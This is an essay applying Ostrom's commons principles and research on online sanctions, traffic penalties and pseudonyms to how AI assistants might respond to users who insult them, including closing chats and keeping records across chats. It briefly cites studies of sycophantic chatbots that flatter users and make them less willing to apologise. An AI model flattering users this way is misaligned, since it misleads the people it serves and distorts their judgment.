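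How editors word warnings also matters. *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* describes an experiment that changed the standard messages to new contributors and found that the most effective tactic depended on why people had joined. The experiment did not vary the number of steps before a block.

There is better evidence on what happens after a block. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, followed 6,026 Wikipedia editors for six months after their first temporary block, typically for a personal attack, harassment or disruptive editing. They left out accounts that existed only to cause trouble. Half of all blocks lasted a day or less. Within six months, 38.5 per cent of the editors had received another block and 30 per cent had stopped taking part in discussions. (The paper's introduction gives a lower figure for reoffending, 18 per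 cent of established members, without explaining the difference.)

Editors blocked for more than a day reoffended just as much as those given shorter blocks, but more of them left within a month (30 per cent, compared with 24 per cent). Administrators choose how long a block lasts, so they may have given longer blocks to worse offenders, which could hide a benefit of longer blocks. An effect as small as the one on Roblox would also be hard to detect among 6,000 people.

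The editors' attitude to the block seems to have mattered more. Those who apologised were less likely to reoffend, while those who challenged the administrators were more likely to. Editors who had their blocks shortened on appeal reoffended much less, although the typical reduction was only 22 hours. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that a successful appeal makes the system seem fair. But administrators mostly grant appeals to editors who admit fault and convincingly promise to stop, and some of these editors would presumably have behaved well anyway.

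### Bans that remove a whole group

Most research on harsher penalties concerns Reddit, which has banned entire forums or "quarantined" them, making them harder to reach. The results are mixed. *The Great Ban* (2024) found that after Reddit banned a large number of forums in 2020, 15.6 per cent of their core users left the site, and a minority of those who stayed became much more toxic. *To Act or React* (2019) found no significant change in how many offensive comments members made after Reddit banned or quarantined hateful forums. *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022) found that toxicity on r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, fell sharply when Reddit quarantined it, but began to rise again within days and had passed its earlier level six months later.

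Users who can go elsewhere may react worst to sanctions. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) found that members of banned communities who were also active on fringe websites became more antisocial on Reddit than members who used only Reddit.

We can learn little from these bans about one assistant and one user, because Reddit was punishing groups. Members who had never broken a rule lost the forum too, just as the children of the ostracised headman near Mount Fuji suffered for his offence. Such people have good reason to be resentful. Bans on individuals at Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, may be more relevant. According to Purdue University's summary of research on those bans, short, harsh bans suit spammers better than people who are unfriendly or harass others.

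### Explain first, then withdraw

Lange and colleagues suggest that an assistant begin with either distancing or soft discouragement. The evidence is thin, but it favours voicing discouragement before or while becoming more distant.

Facebook's hidden comments are the closest thing to a test of distancing without an explanation. Users whose comments were hidden lost some of their audience without a warning, and their behaviour didn't change. Users whose comments were deleted with a warning broke the rules about half as often. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the hidden comments were milder and deletion is a stronger penalty even without a warning. An assistant's tone is also easier to notice than a hidden comment, though users may still misread a curt reply.

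On Alexa, 47.1 per cent of users offended again after a rebuke followed by a new subject, compared with 46.6 per cent after polite avoidance followed by a new subject. Objecting to the remark therefore made almost no difference to repeat offences, provided that the bot moved on. Li and colleagues still saw a reason to object, because many of the remarks were sexual comments to a female voice, and a bot that never mentions them may suggest that they are acceptable. The result also supports having an assistant object once, briefly, and then return to the task, while asking users to examine their motives looks like a mistake.

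*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) studied 11.8 million cases in which Reddit moderators removed a user's content. For routine violations, a fuller explanation was associated with less rule-breaking afterwards, but for serious ones it was sometimes associated with more. Users were also more likely to stay and follow the rules when the notice came from a bot than when it came from a human moderator. Bots may have handled the easier cases, but the study gives no sign that people ignore a warning because a machine sent it.

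After every penalty measured on Roblox and Wikipedia, a substantial share of people offended again. Reoffending matters less when an AI assistant disengages, because refusing a harmful request does some good even if the user never reforms.

Lange and colleagues leave open what should happen when a user apologises, but the Wikipedia results also offer some evidence on this. Editors who apologised, and those whose block an administrator cut short, were the least likely to cause trouble again. This is only a correlation, but restoring the friendly tone after a first apology would be simple for an assistant to try, and a company could easily measure whether the insults resumed.

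## Do one user and one assistant share anything to govern?

A vandal on Wikipedia spoils a page that other people read, and a hateful commenter on Facebook spoils a discussion among other people. Warnings and blocks on those sites protect something many people share. A person who insults an assistant in a private chat spoils nothing that another user can see. Ostrom's principles are about groups that share a resource, so we first need to know whether a chat involves a shared resource.

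An insult may harm the assistant, if it has interests, but that is different from depleting a resource the user and assistant share. A herdsman who kicks his neighbour does wrong, but he doesn't overgraze the pasture. If there is a shared resource, it must lie outside the chat, where many people's chats could affect it.

### Four candidates for a commons

A common-pool resource is both hard to fence off and used up as people take from it. Here is how four candidates do on those two tests:

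| Candidate | Hard to keep people out? | Does one person's use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | No | Yes |
| Safety of third parties | Mostly | No |
| Conversation data used in training | No | No |
| Norms of civility | Yes | No, but rudeness may erode them |

Computing capacity is limited because a chip working on one user's reply can't work on someone else's at the same time. But the company can keep people out by requiring an account or capping the number of messages. A canal owner with that kind of control over every farmer's gate would not need guards. Rudeness also has little to do with how much capacity a person uses. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, cite a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users' "please" and "thank you" cost the company millions. By that measure, a curt user takes less capacity from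 others than a polite one does.

**The safety of third parties** fails the other test, that one person's use must leave less for others. An assistant that refuses to make a pornographic deepfake protects one person, whose safety is not a resource that others draw on. Refusing to help with a terrorist attack on a train protects all the passengers, and nobody could exclude any of them from that benefit, but one passenger's safety leaves no less for the others.

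Conversation data fails both tests for a common-pool resource, because a company can restrict access to it and engineers can reuse a conversation without using it up. Training does let one user affect another, though. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which people give high ratings to agreeable replies, and training on those ratings makes the model more deferential to everybody. In that sense, users jointly shape the model's manners. But the company decides which conversations and ratings to train on, so it can discard the abusive ones without asking users to restrain themselves.

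Norms of civility come closest to a shared resource. Nobody can stop a rude person from benefiting from other people's politeness. Civility isn't strictly a common-pool resource, because enjoying politeness doesn't use it up, but each rude person may make others a little ruder, much as a polluter spoils a lake without drawing water from it. Hardin's arithmetic would still apply, because the rude person gets all the relief of venting while everyone shares the harm. This argument assumes that swearing at an AI assistant makes people ruder to one another.

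### Does rudeness to machines carry over to people?

Ranting at a chatbot might make someone less likely to lash out at people, or it might become a habit. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* calls the first effect "relief" and the second "practice", and judges practice more likely on the evidence so far.

Bernays and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They asked American supervisors to work with ChatGPT on a public statement about a toy that had prompted health complaints. Depending on their group, the supervisors had to blame ChatGPT by saying it should be ashamed of its answers, express anger at it, praise it or stay neutral. Everyone then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to test a product. Raters who didn't know each writer's group scored 151 emails for hostility from 1 to 5. The average was 2.08 after blaming ChatGPT and 1.21 after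 praising it.

The gap is sizeable, but Bernays and colleagues report differences only between blaming and praising. Without a difference between blaming and staying neutral, we can't tell whether blaming made people harsher or praising made them kinder. The participants had also been told to be unpleasant, which isn't the same as losing one's temper, and they wrote the email in the same session.

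Other experiments have tested the effect of dealing with a machine at all, rudely or not. Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, had people spend two and a half minutes writing a funny photo caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but half the participants thought it was a person called Alex. Everyone then rated a caption supposedly written by somebody else. Those who knew they had worked with an AI rated the caption lower, and a second experiment found the same.

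The effect was small. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had knowingly worked with an AI would give the lower mark about 57 per cent of the time. People were also more demanding towards the AI than towards "Alex", but not significantly less polite, so the harsher marks are not evidence that rudeness spreads.

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 people. Each person played ten rounds of a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by cheating. Some thought their partner was a human and others thought it was a bot, but it was always a program. They then played ten rounds with a real person. In the first experiment, the odds of cooperating with that person were about half as high among people who thought they had just played a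 bot as among those who thought they had played a human. In the second experiment, they were about three-quarters as high. The second figure is more reliable, because in the first experiment people who thought they had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was one too.

In some games the program always cooperated, and in others it played "tit for tat", copying whatever the participant had done in the previous round. Both strategies made people more cooperative with the next person than a program that chose at random did, and tit for tat seemed to work somewhat better. Harrell and Traeger compared each strategy only with random play, so the difference between the two may be due to chance. In the second experiment, the benefit of both had disappeared by about the fifth round.

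This gives some support to Lange and colleagues' idea that an assistant's engagement should depend on how the user behaves. It doesn't support a gradual response, because tit for tat answers the first offence immediately and in kind, and forgives just as fast.

Two studies found no general effect. In *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin (2019) surveyed and observed 274 people to compare their politeness towards digital assistants with their general politeness. They had expected that barking orders at Siri would make people ruder, but they found little reason to worry about adults, according to their university's announcement, *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (BYU, 2019). They suspected that children would be different.

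In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chats had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. The experiment is stronger evidence than a survey and covers weeks instead of minutes, but participants were not asked to be rude to Replika.

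Children do copy what they learn from an assistant, but not with everyone. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) had an animated assistant teach 22 children that saying "bungo" would make it talk faster. When a parent later spoke slowly, 68 per cent tried the word, mostly as a joke, but only 18 per cent tried it on a researcher they had just met. A child who orders an assistant about may likewise know not to do the same to a teacher.

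In *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, Lima and Morisseau (2025) conclude that there is little evidence that people carry abuse of assistants into real life. They point to earlier fears about violent video games, which researchers have since largely reassessed. They also discuss a 2018 study by Strait and colleagues, which found that people who were abusive towards robots were also more abusive on Twitter. Strait and colleagues attributed this to antisocial people behaving badly everywhere rather than to carry-over.

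There is better evidence that people pick up habits from how a chatbot treats *them*. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments in which flattering advice made people less likely to apologise and more convinced they were right. This fits Lange and colleagues' worry that users will come to expect relationships without friction. But in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people who had talked to a chatbot that always agreed with them then expressed more agreement with the next person. So an indulgent chatbot may make people more agreeable in some ways and less agreeable in others.

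Any carry-over may be greater when an assistant seems more human. Burton and Gaskin thought adults were unaffected because they did not see Siri as very humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. Kim and McGill's research, summarised in LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, found that people who saw robots behaving emotionally (dancing, for instance) were more willing to support inhumane workplace practices, such as replacing workers' meals with shakes. One of their experiments found the reverse, so the pattern isn't settled.

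An assistant that acts hurt when insulted could strengthen the carry-over that its response was meant to prevent. Gu and colleagues want assistants to answer demeaning messages calmly and assertively, and to make clear that they are machines. "I'll stick to the code from here" would fit this advice, but "That really hurt me" would not.

Dealing with machines can affect how people treat one another for a few minutes in an experiment, but nobody has shown that insulting an assistant makes people ruder to others for longer than that. Gu and colleagues take the danger seriously but say that its size and duration in real life are unclear. So civility is at best a possible commons, and the public shares it, not the user and the assistant.

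### An account is not a membership

Ostrom's first principle is clear boundaries. In her cases, boundaries let farmers know who else was sharing the water, and so who would benefit if they held back. AI chats have boundaries too, in that each account has an owner and each chat has a beginning. The company can use the account to identify whom to serve and bill, but the user doesn't know who the other users are, has no obligations to them and can't see whether they are behaving.

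Drawing the boundary around all of an assistant's users would not help, because no account system can mark out everyone who shares the resource. If the resource is civility, those people include the user's colleagues and the stranger behind the user in a queue, who may never have used an assistant. If it is the safety of people who might appear in deepfakes, practically anyone could be affected.

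The first half of Ostrom's second principle, that rules should fit local conditions, applies fairly well to assistants. A village needs one opening day for everyone, even if it ruins some people's beans. But an assistant can adapt to a single person, such as a novelist who explains that the cruelty in her messages belongs to a character.

Without such an explanation, a general-purpose assistant often can't tell whether a user is being abusive, because the same words may be abuse in one home and a game in another. Lima and Morisseau note that Amazon's European websites offer free add-ons that make Alexa insult its owner, which suggests some people enjoy trading insults with a machine. They also think some insults may simply release tension. An assistant could ask, but an abusive user could falsely claim to be writing a novel.

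The other half of the principle, that benefits should match what people put in, has almost no counterpart between a user and an assistant. A Valencian farmer got water in return for helping to clean the canal, but a subscriber pays a company for a service and doesn't get a larger share of anything by being polite. Lange and colleagues ask for proportionality, but they mean that the response should match the offence, which falls under graduated sanctions.

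### Who can change the rules?

The third principle, collective choice, is missing from the chat. A user can often change how an assistant talks, but this is like a farmer choosing what to plant, which doesn't change the rules for sharing water. The company sets the rules on abuse, and neither the user nor the assistant has a vote on them. Anthropic has interviewed a model about its preferences, but the company decides what to do with the answers.

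Companies have sometimes consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries on how its models should behave, and changed parts of its Model Spec in response. Lange and colleagues also call for continuing consultation, particularly on the needs of vulnerable and marginalised users.

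*Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (Frey, Keegan and Krafft, 2019) applies Ostrom's work to online institutions and offers a way to judge such attempts. It examines what it calls the constitutional layer, the rules that settle how an institution changes its rules and who takes part. By this standard, neither exercise was collective choice. The participants influenced the content of the rules, but the company chose the questions, decided which answers to adopt, and could decide never to ask again. A sample of 1,000 may represent users' opinions well, but nearly everyone subject to the rules still has no part in changing them.

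Consultation may still have practical benefits. In the laboratory game run by Marcin and colleagues, punishment worked better on players who had voted for it, so users might also accept a sanction more readily if people like them had helped write the rule. Frey and colleagues warn that suggestion boxes and non-binding polls can make rules seem more legitimate without giving anyone power over them, so a designer who wants only compliance has no reason to go further.

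One argument is that users don't need a vote if they can easily leave. When people can easily move between online communities, those who run them have to take members' wishes into account or lose members. Someone who dislikes how one assistant behaves can similarly try another. But this gives the most influence to customers whom companies are afraid of losing, including people who want to swear at their software without being stopped. The people such a user might later bully can't influence the company by cancelling a subscription.

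Ostrom's seventh principle, recognition of the right to organise, assumes that users have made their own rules. Suppose a user and an assistant agree that insults are part of a game. The agreement holds only as long as the company permits it, so they have permission rather than a right. Users could form an association and write a code of conduct for chats, but no company would have to apply it. The villagers in Yamanaka could decide among themselves to overlook tree-cutting during the depression, but an assistant's users have no comparable way to relax a rule that has become unreasonable.

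### No one else sees the penalty

The largest difference between a commons and a private chat is that only the user and the assistant are present in the chat. A small fine at Castellón could reassure the neighbours as well as deter the offender.

When an assistant responds to insults by saying that it will stick to the code, the user learns that it has noticed them, and may resent this mild response less than a harsh one. But no other user finds out. A fined farmer could at least take his fine as a sign that the guard would catch his neighbours too. An abusive user may realise that the assistant would object to anyone's insults, but has no reason to care.

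Polite users get the same help from an assistant whether or not other people are rude to it, so nobody is polite only on condition that others are. A farmer who waits his turn for water, by contrast, gets less when others steal, so he needs to know that he isn't being exploited.

The absence of bystanders therefore weakens the case for copying Ostrom's small fines more than the case for having assistants respond to abuse. A response in a chat has to be justified by what it does for the user, the assistant or a possible victim. An assistant can also let an outburst pass without other people concluding that the rules have failed and no longer cooperating.

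Lima and Morisseau argue that a private exchange between a user and a machine is unlikely to reinforce a social norm, whereas people who overhear sexist remarks to a female-voiced assistant may take them to be about real women. Other people can overhear a smart speaker in a kitchen or an assistant in a shared work channel. If a father calls the speaker a stupid cow in front of his children, they also hear whether it objects. In these settings, a mild public response could do some of what a fine did in a village, because the people who hear it know the offender and will go on dealing with him.

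### Could published figures reassure other users?

A company could try to make up for the lack of bystanders by publishing how often its assistant withdraws from abusive users. People would learn that the rules are in force without seeing any particular case, and the taxpayers Levi describes did not need to see an evader get caught either.

A bare total of closed chats would tell outsiders little. Suppose a company announces that its assistant closed 50,000 chats last month because of abuse. That would be most of the abusive chats if there were 60,000, but only one in a hundred if there were 5 million. Ostrom had the same problem with Castellón's fines, so she estimated how many chances the farmers had to steal. Outsiders can't make even a rough estimate for assistants. Lima and Morisseau point out that companies don't release people's conversations with their assistants, so nobody outside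 can measure how common insults are. A useful report would have to give the number of abusive chats and the share in which the assistant responded, and explain how the company recognised abuse.

The figures could also backfire. If they were high, users would learn that abuse is common, and some might conclude that it is normal. The monitoring trials in six countries showed that publicity doesn't reliably make people more willing to do their part, even in a real commons.

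But even perfect figures on insults would interest few users, because other people's insults don't affect them. Figures on harmful requests would be more useful. A teenager who fears that classmates will make a deepfake of her has reason to want to know how often assistants refuse such requests, and so does her school. The figures might also deter people from trying. They would inform the public about a safety measure, but they wouldn't provide assurance in Ostrom's sense, because the teenager isn't restraining herself in exchange for others' restraint.

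## Can sanctions escalate if the user can start a new chat?

A penalty can rise with each offence only if somebody remembers the earlier ones. In the villages Ostrom studied, nearly everybody remembered them. An assistant that sees only the current conversation treats anyone who opens a new chat as a new user, even if that person insulted it five minutes ago.

### A penalty that counts offences

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, gives a simple model of Ostrom's fifth principle. It uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Harré measures the results in years of jail, so lower numbers are better:

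| Your choice | Your sentence if the other cooperates | Your sentence if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 0 | 2 |

Defecting saves you a year whatever the other player does. But if both of you reason this way, you each serve two years instead of one.

Harré then gives each player a counter, k, which records how many times they have defected. Anyone who defects serves an extra λ × k years, where λ (lambda) sets how severe the system is. Since defecting saves exactly one year, it stops being worthwhile once λ × k is greater than 1.

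Suppose λ is 0.4. The first defection adds nothing to the sentence, because the counter is still at zero. The second adds 0.4 years and the third adds 0.8, so the player still gains from both. The fourth would add 1.2, so a selfish player stops after the third. Harré expects players who look ahead to stop sooner, because they can see the penalties building up.

That holds only if players can't reset the counter. A player who can will defect three times, reset it, and defect three more times. If resetting has no downside, the player will do it after every defection, and the extra sentence will always be zero, whether λ is 0.4 or 100.

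### What a clean record costs

*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of formal models of the commons, gives the usual condition for a penalty to deter. The chance of detection, p, times the penalty, s, must exceed the gain from breaking the rule, b. This assumes that caught offenders have to bear the penalty.

A user who can start again has another option. Let c be the re-entry cost, meaning whatever it costs a sanctioned user to start again with a clean record. If the penalty would cost the user more than c, the user will restart instead. So no penalty ever costs more than c, and it deters only if

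p × min(s, c) > b

where min(s, c) is the smaller of the two.

In this invented example, an assistant notices 90 per cent of insults, so p is 0.9. The user gains 1 from each insult, and the assistant's three penalties would impose losses of 1, 3 and 9 on the same scale. The last three columns give the expected loss from an insult at each step, which has to be greater than 1 to deter the user.

| Step | Penalty | Restarting is impossible | Restarting costs 5 | Restarting costs 0.5 |
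|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When a user loses 5 by restarting, the scale works much as Ostrom would want. The first penalty is too mild to deter abuse, but the second and third deter it. When the user loses only 0.5 by restarting, no penalty deters abuse, and the user gains a net 0.55 from every insult. Making the third penalty a hundred times harsher would not help. In this example, no penalty can work unless the loss from restarting is greater than b/p, or about 1.11.

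An assistant does have one advantage over a canal guard, because monitoring takes it no extra work. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* describes a game, devised by Weissing and Ostrom, between a farmer taking his turn at the water and another waiting for his. A bigger fine doesn't necessarily reduce theft in this game, because it lets the waiting farmer watch less often and still deter the other. An assistant has to read every message to answer it, so its p depends only on how well it recognises abuse.

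Users also differ in how much they lose by starting a new chat. The woman with the twelve spreadsheets has spent forty minutes explaining her files and would have to explain them again. Someone who opened the chat only to be cruel loses nothing of value. The threat of losing a conversation therefore mostly deters frustrated people with real work to do, and hardly deters the most determined abusers.

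### New chats and edited messages

When Claude closes a chat, the user can open another immediately. The user can also edit an earlier message in the closed chat and continue from there in a new branch. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose important long-running conversations.

This protects the woman with the spreadsheets, but it also removes most of the remaining effort of re-entry. She could return to the last message before her first insult in a few seconds and continue with her files and explanations in place and the insults gone. For a user who knows about it, c is probably nearer to 0.5 than to 5, and the closed chat is more an interruption than a penalty.

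Anthropic let its models end chats mainly for their possible welfare, so it may not mind that this deters nobody. The lack of deterrence matters more to anyone who wants to treat closing the chat as the most severe of a set of graduated sanctions, because a user who starts a new chat is back at the mildest one.

Losing the record does more damage when the user is making harmful requests, because the assistant loses evidence it needs to judge later questions, which is a bigger problem than the user escaping a penalty. Claude's extra caution after a child-safety refusal applies only within that conversation. If the user then asks about befriending a shy child in a new chat, Claude can't see the earlier request that made the question alarming.

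### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

Online communities had this problem long before chatbots. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in a support group. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined another.

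Friedman and Resnick modelled a large community whose members meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. In each round, some members leave and newcomers replace them. Members can sustain cooperation under permanent names by following a simple rule, which is to cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, and cheat only those who broke the rule in the previous round. The rule fails if members can change names freely, because someone who cheats can return in the next round as a newcomer.

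The community can still get people to cooperate by making newcomers "pay their dues". Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to tolerate it until they build a record. Taking a new name would mean going through this again, which is enough to deter people from doing it. If a tenth of the members leave in each round, this arrangement achieves about 95 per cent of the benefit of full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that a large community in which people occasionally make mistakes can't do significantly better. Honest newcomers bear most of the 5 per cent loss because established members can't tell them from returning cheats.

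An assistant could impose dues by being curt or unhelpful at the start of every chat, but this would mostly hurt civil users. If one chat in 200 is abusive, the assistant would give worse help in 199 civil chats for every abusive one. In Friedman and Resnick's game, the established member gains half of what the newcomer loses, whereas nobody gains from a curt assistant.

They also considered entry fees, which raise c directly. A fee high enough to deter rich members keeps poor ones out. Charging for each new chat would have the same problem, because it would exclude poor users but barely bother a wealthy user who enjoys being cruel.

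Ford and Strauss of MIT blame such failures on disposable identities, not anonymity itself. They would give each person one lasting pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick had already shown how an intermediary could issue one without learning whose it is. The applicant puts a letter with her chosen pseudonym into an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies this second signature onto the letter, which she can show to anyone. Encryption can do the same online.

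With such a system, an AI company could recognise a returning offender without knowing who they were. But it would have to treat people without a certificate worse than people with one, or abusive users would not apply for one. Users could also escape sanctions by moving to a competitor's assistant, unless the companies shared their records.

### Drivers who give away their penalty points

Traffic law provides some evidence on how people respond when penalties depend on their record. In July 2022, the Australian state of Queensland raised its speeding fines. For drivers caught 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, it also raised the demerit points from one to three. A driver who collects twelve points in three years can lose their licence.

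In *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026) compared people whom fixed cameras caught just before the change with people caught just after it. Reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13 per cent, where both fines and points went up, but they found no comparable effect where only the fine went up. The points may not explain the whole drop, since the fine in that band also rose the most in proportion, from 183 to 431 Australian dollars. Still, the result fits the idea that people care about a record that can eventually make them lose something important.

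Some drivers got rid of the record instead. Fixed cameras photograph the driver's face, but mobile cameras may photograph the car from behind. The car's owner can then name somebody else as the driver, and that person takes the fine and the points. After the change, owners caught by mobile cameras did this more often in the one band where the points had risen. Falsely naming somebody is a crime in Queensland, so c was well above zero for these owners, and some apparently did it anyway. For a chat user c is lower, because opening a new chat is legal and takes one click.

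### Why start with a penalty that doesn't deter?

In the invented example, the first penalty fails to deter even when the user can't start a new chat. A flat penalty of 1.2 would deter even the first insult, because 0.9 × 1.2 is 1.08, so it is not obvious why penalties should start lower.

Economists who study crime have debated a version of this question. In Gary Becker's framework, as Gauriot and Wisniewska summarise it, a penalty deters when the expected loss from it is greater than the expected benefit of the offence. This doesn't require a harsher penalty for a second offence than for a first, if both do the same harm. A designer who cared only about deterrence, and who knew that users would restart rather than lose more than c, might impose the full c straight away. But Polinsky and Rubinfeld argued in 1991 that rising penalties can strengthen the incentive to comply as an offender's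 record grows.

The evidence is mixed on how large a first penalty should be. Among the earlier studies that Gauriot and Wisniewska review, one found that getting a speeding ticket had a large effect on later speeding, while a higher fine added little. Another found that drivers who received harsher fines committed fewer traffic offences afterwards. If the first result holds more generally, a mild first penalty deters nearly as well as a harsher one.

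A better argument for starting low is that the judge may be wrong. Take a million chats, of which 0.5 per cent are abusive. The assistant correctly flags 95 per cent of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. That sounds accurate, but there are so many civil chats that the false alarms outnumber the real ones:

| | Abusive chats | Civil chats | Share of flagged chats that are abusive |
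|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 5,000 | 995,000 | |
| Flagged once | 4,750 | 9,950 | 32% |
| Flagged twice, if errors are independent | 4,513 | 100 | 98% |

An assistant that closed the chat at the first flag would shut out nearly 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Making a mild remark at the first flag and closing the chat at the second would wrongly shut out about 100, but it would also let about 240 more abusive users stay. Being wrong two times out of three is tolerable when the first penalty is a remark such as "The insults aren't helping us finish."

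*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* makes a similar point about the grim trigger strategy, in which a player responds to a single violation by never cooperating again. One false alarm then ends cooperation permanently. If the first penalty is small, both sides can correct the mistake and continue.

There is also an old argument, in a passage quoted in *The Legal Doctrine of Responsibility in Cases of Insanity*, that everyone can see when a punishment is too light to work and raise it, whereas an excessive punishment is hard to recognise. An assistant's maker is in much the same position. If the first response is too weak, the insults continue in the chat, where the assistant can read them, but if it is too strong, an innocent user may leave without saying why.

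Restarting also undermines this benefit. An abusive user who opens a new chat after every first flag never gets a second one. Each chat therefore falls in the row of the table where a flagged user is probably innocent, and the assistant has good reason to be mild.

Formal models do not settle whether graduated penalties are best, partly because "graduated" means different things in different models. According to *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020), *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous* (Iwasa and Lee, 2013) showed that fines that grow with the size of the offence may give people the highest total payoff, in a static model where punishing costs nothing. In Couto and colleagues' own model, the fine grows with the number of people in the group who fail to contribute. When the risk of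 a shared disaster was low, groups that scaled both fines and enforcement costs this way succeeded more than three times as often as groups that kept both fixed. Shimao and Nakamaru had found strict punishment better among neighbours, and Couto and colleagues think the answer may depend on the details of the dilemma. The fines in Couto and colleagues' model and in Iwasa and Lee's don't depend on how often a person has offended, which an assistant would have to track.

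### When the assistant makes the same mistake twice

The figure of 98 per cent is right only if the two flags are independent, so that a civil user who has been wrongly flagged once has only a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged again. Often they are not independent. If a novelist is drafting a scene with a brutal father and the assistant mistakes the father's lines for abuse in one message, it will probably make the same mistake in the next, because that message will contain similar dialogue.

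Suppose the assistant misjudges half of the 9,950 wrongly flagged civil users again for the same reason. About 4,975 civil users would then be flagged twice, instead of 100. Only 48 per cent of the users flagged twice would be abusive, so closing the chat at that point would be wrong more often than right. If the assistant repeated every mistake, a second flag would add no evidence that a user is abusive.

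Asking another copy of the same model for a second opinion would not help much, because copies that agree may share an error. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), which sets out rules for AI agents that jointly maintain a store of knowledge, warns that agents built on the same model do not judge independently.

A second flag is informative when there is new evidence since the first. If the assistant says after the first flag that the insults aren't helping, the novelist can explain the scene, and most frustrated people would presumably calm down or get back to the task. If the assistant silently turns cooler, the novelist has no reason to explain, and the second flag is likely to be wrong for the same reason as the first.

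### Is leaving a punishment?

People who refuse to deal with someone are often punishing them. *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* describes ostracism as refusing repeat business. Ostracism has no immediate cost for the punisher, prevents further offences by the person shunned, and can motivate people to cooperate.

Whether exclusion hurts depends on what alternatives the person has. The ostracised headman near Mount Fuji had to travel to distant towns to trade. A user whose chat has closed can open a new one and immediately get the same help from the same model, which has no record of the earlier chat.

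Ordinary relationships also give both people a reason to behave. Friedman and Resnick point to models in which either partner can leave and find a new one. Cooperation lasts in these models only if starting over leaves people worse off, for instance because new partners trust each other with very little at first. Most assistants are fully helpful from the first message, which is good for users but means that they lose nothing by starting over.

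Closing a chat is therefore more an exit than a sanction. It can still be worthwhile if the aim is to spare the model, because it ends that exchange, although the user can continue the abuse in a new chat.

An experiment suggests that penalties can be less effective when people can leave. Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, had 144 students play in groups of six whose members changed every round. Each student could give up 10 units to give the other five 20 to share. Some students paid a fine of 5 when they didn't help, and some could also sit out a round for free.

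Students helped 15 per cent of the time when there were no fines and no exit, and 55 per cent when there were only fines. With both fines and an exit, they helped 45 per cent of the time in the rounds they played. The drop from 55 to 45 per cent is only weakly significant, so it may be due to chance. The students who sat out were mostly those who had cooperated least before. Players also lost the benefit of fines when they could leave. They finished with 133 units on average when there were only fines, but with 115 when they could also leave, the same as with no fines.

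Leaving should weaken an assistant's penalties more than it weakened these fines, because a student who sat out a round earned nothing from it, while a user who opens a new chat gets full service.

But the experiment also gives a reason not to take the formula for deterrence too literally. A fine of 5 more than tripled the rate of helping, although by the formula it should have had no effect, since helping cost 10. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that the fine drew attention to misbehaviour and led people to see the choice as a moral one. A remark from an assistant might have the same effect on people who are willing to be reminded.

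By contrast, when students received a bonus of 5 for helping, being able to leave raised cooperation from 32 to 49 per cent. A company might therefore do better to give users something they would not want to lose. For example, an assistant is more useful if it remembers a user's projects and preferences, and a user who abandoned the account to escape a bad record would lose those memories too.

### Should an assistant remember abuse from earlier chats?

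If a record lasted beyond one chat, a sanctioned user would have to open a new account to start over, which is more trouble than clicking to start a new chat. Johnson considers AI agents that may forget their own punishments, and concludes that the surrounding system has to enforce any restriction. The same solution works for an assistant, although here the model that forgets is the one imposing the sanction. The model doesn't need to remember anything, because the company's software can keep the record and pass it to the model at the start of each chat.

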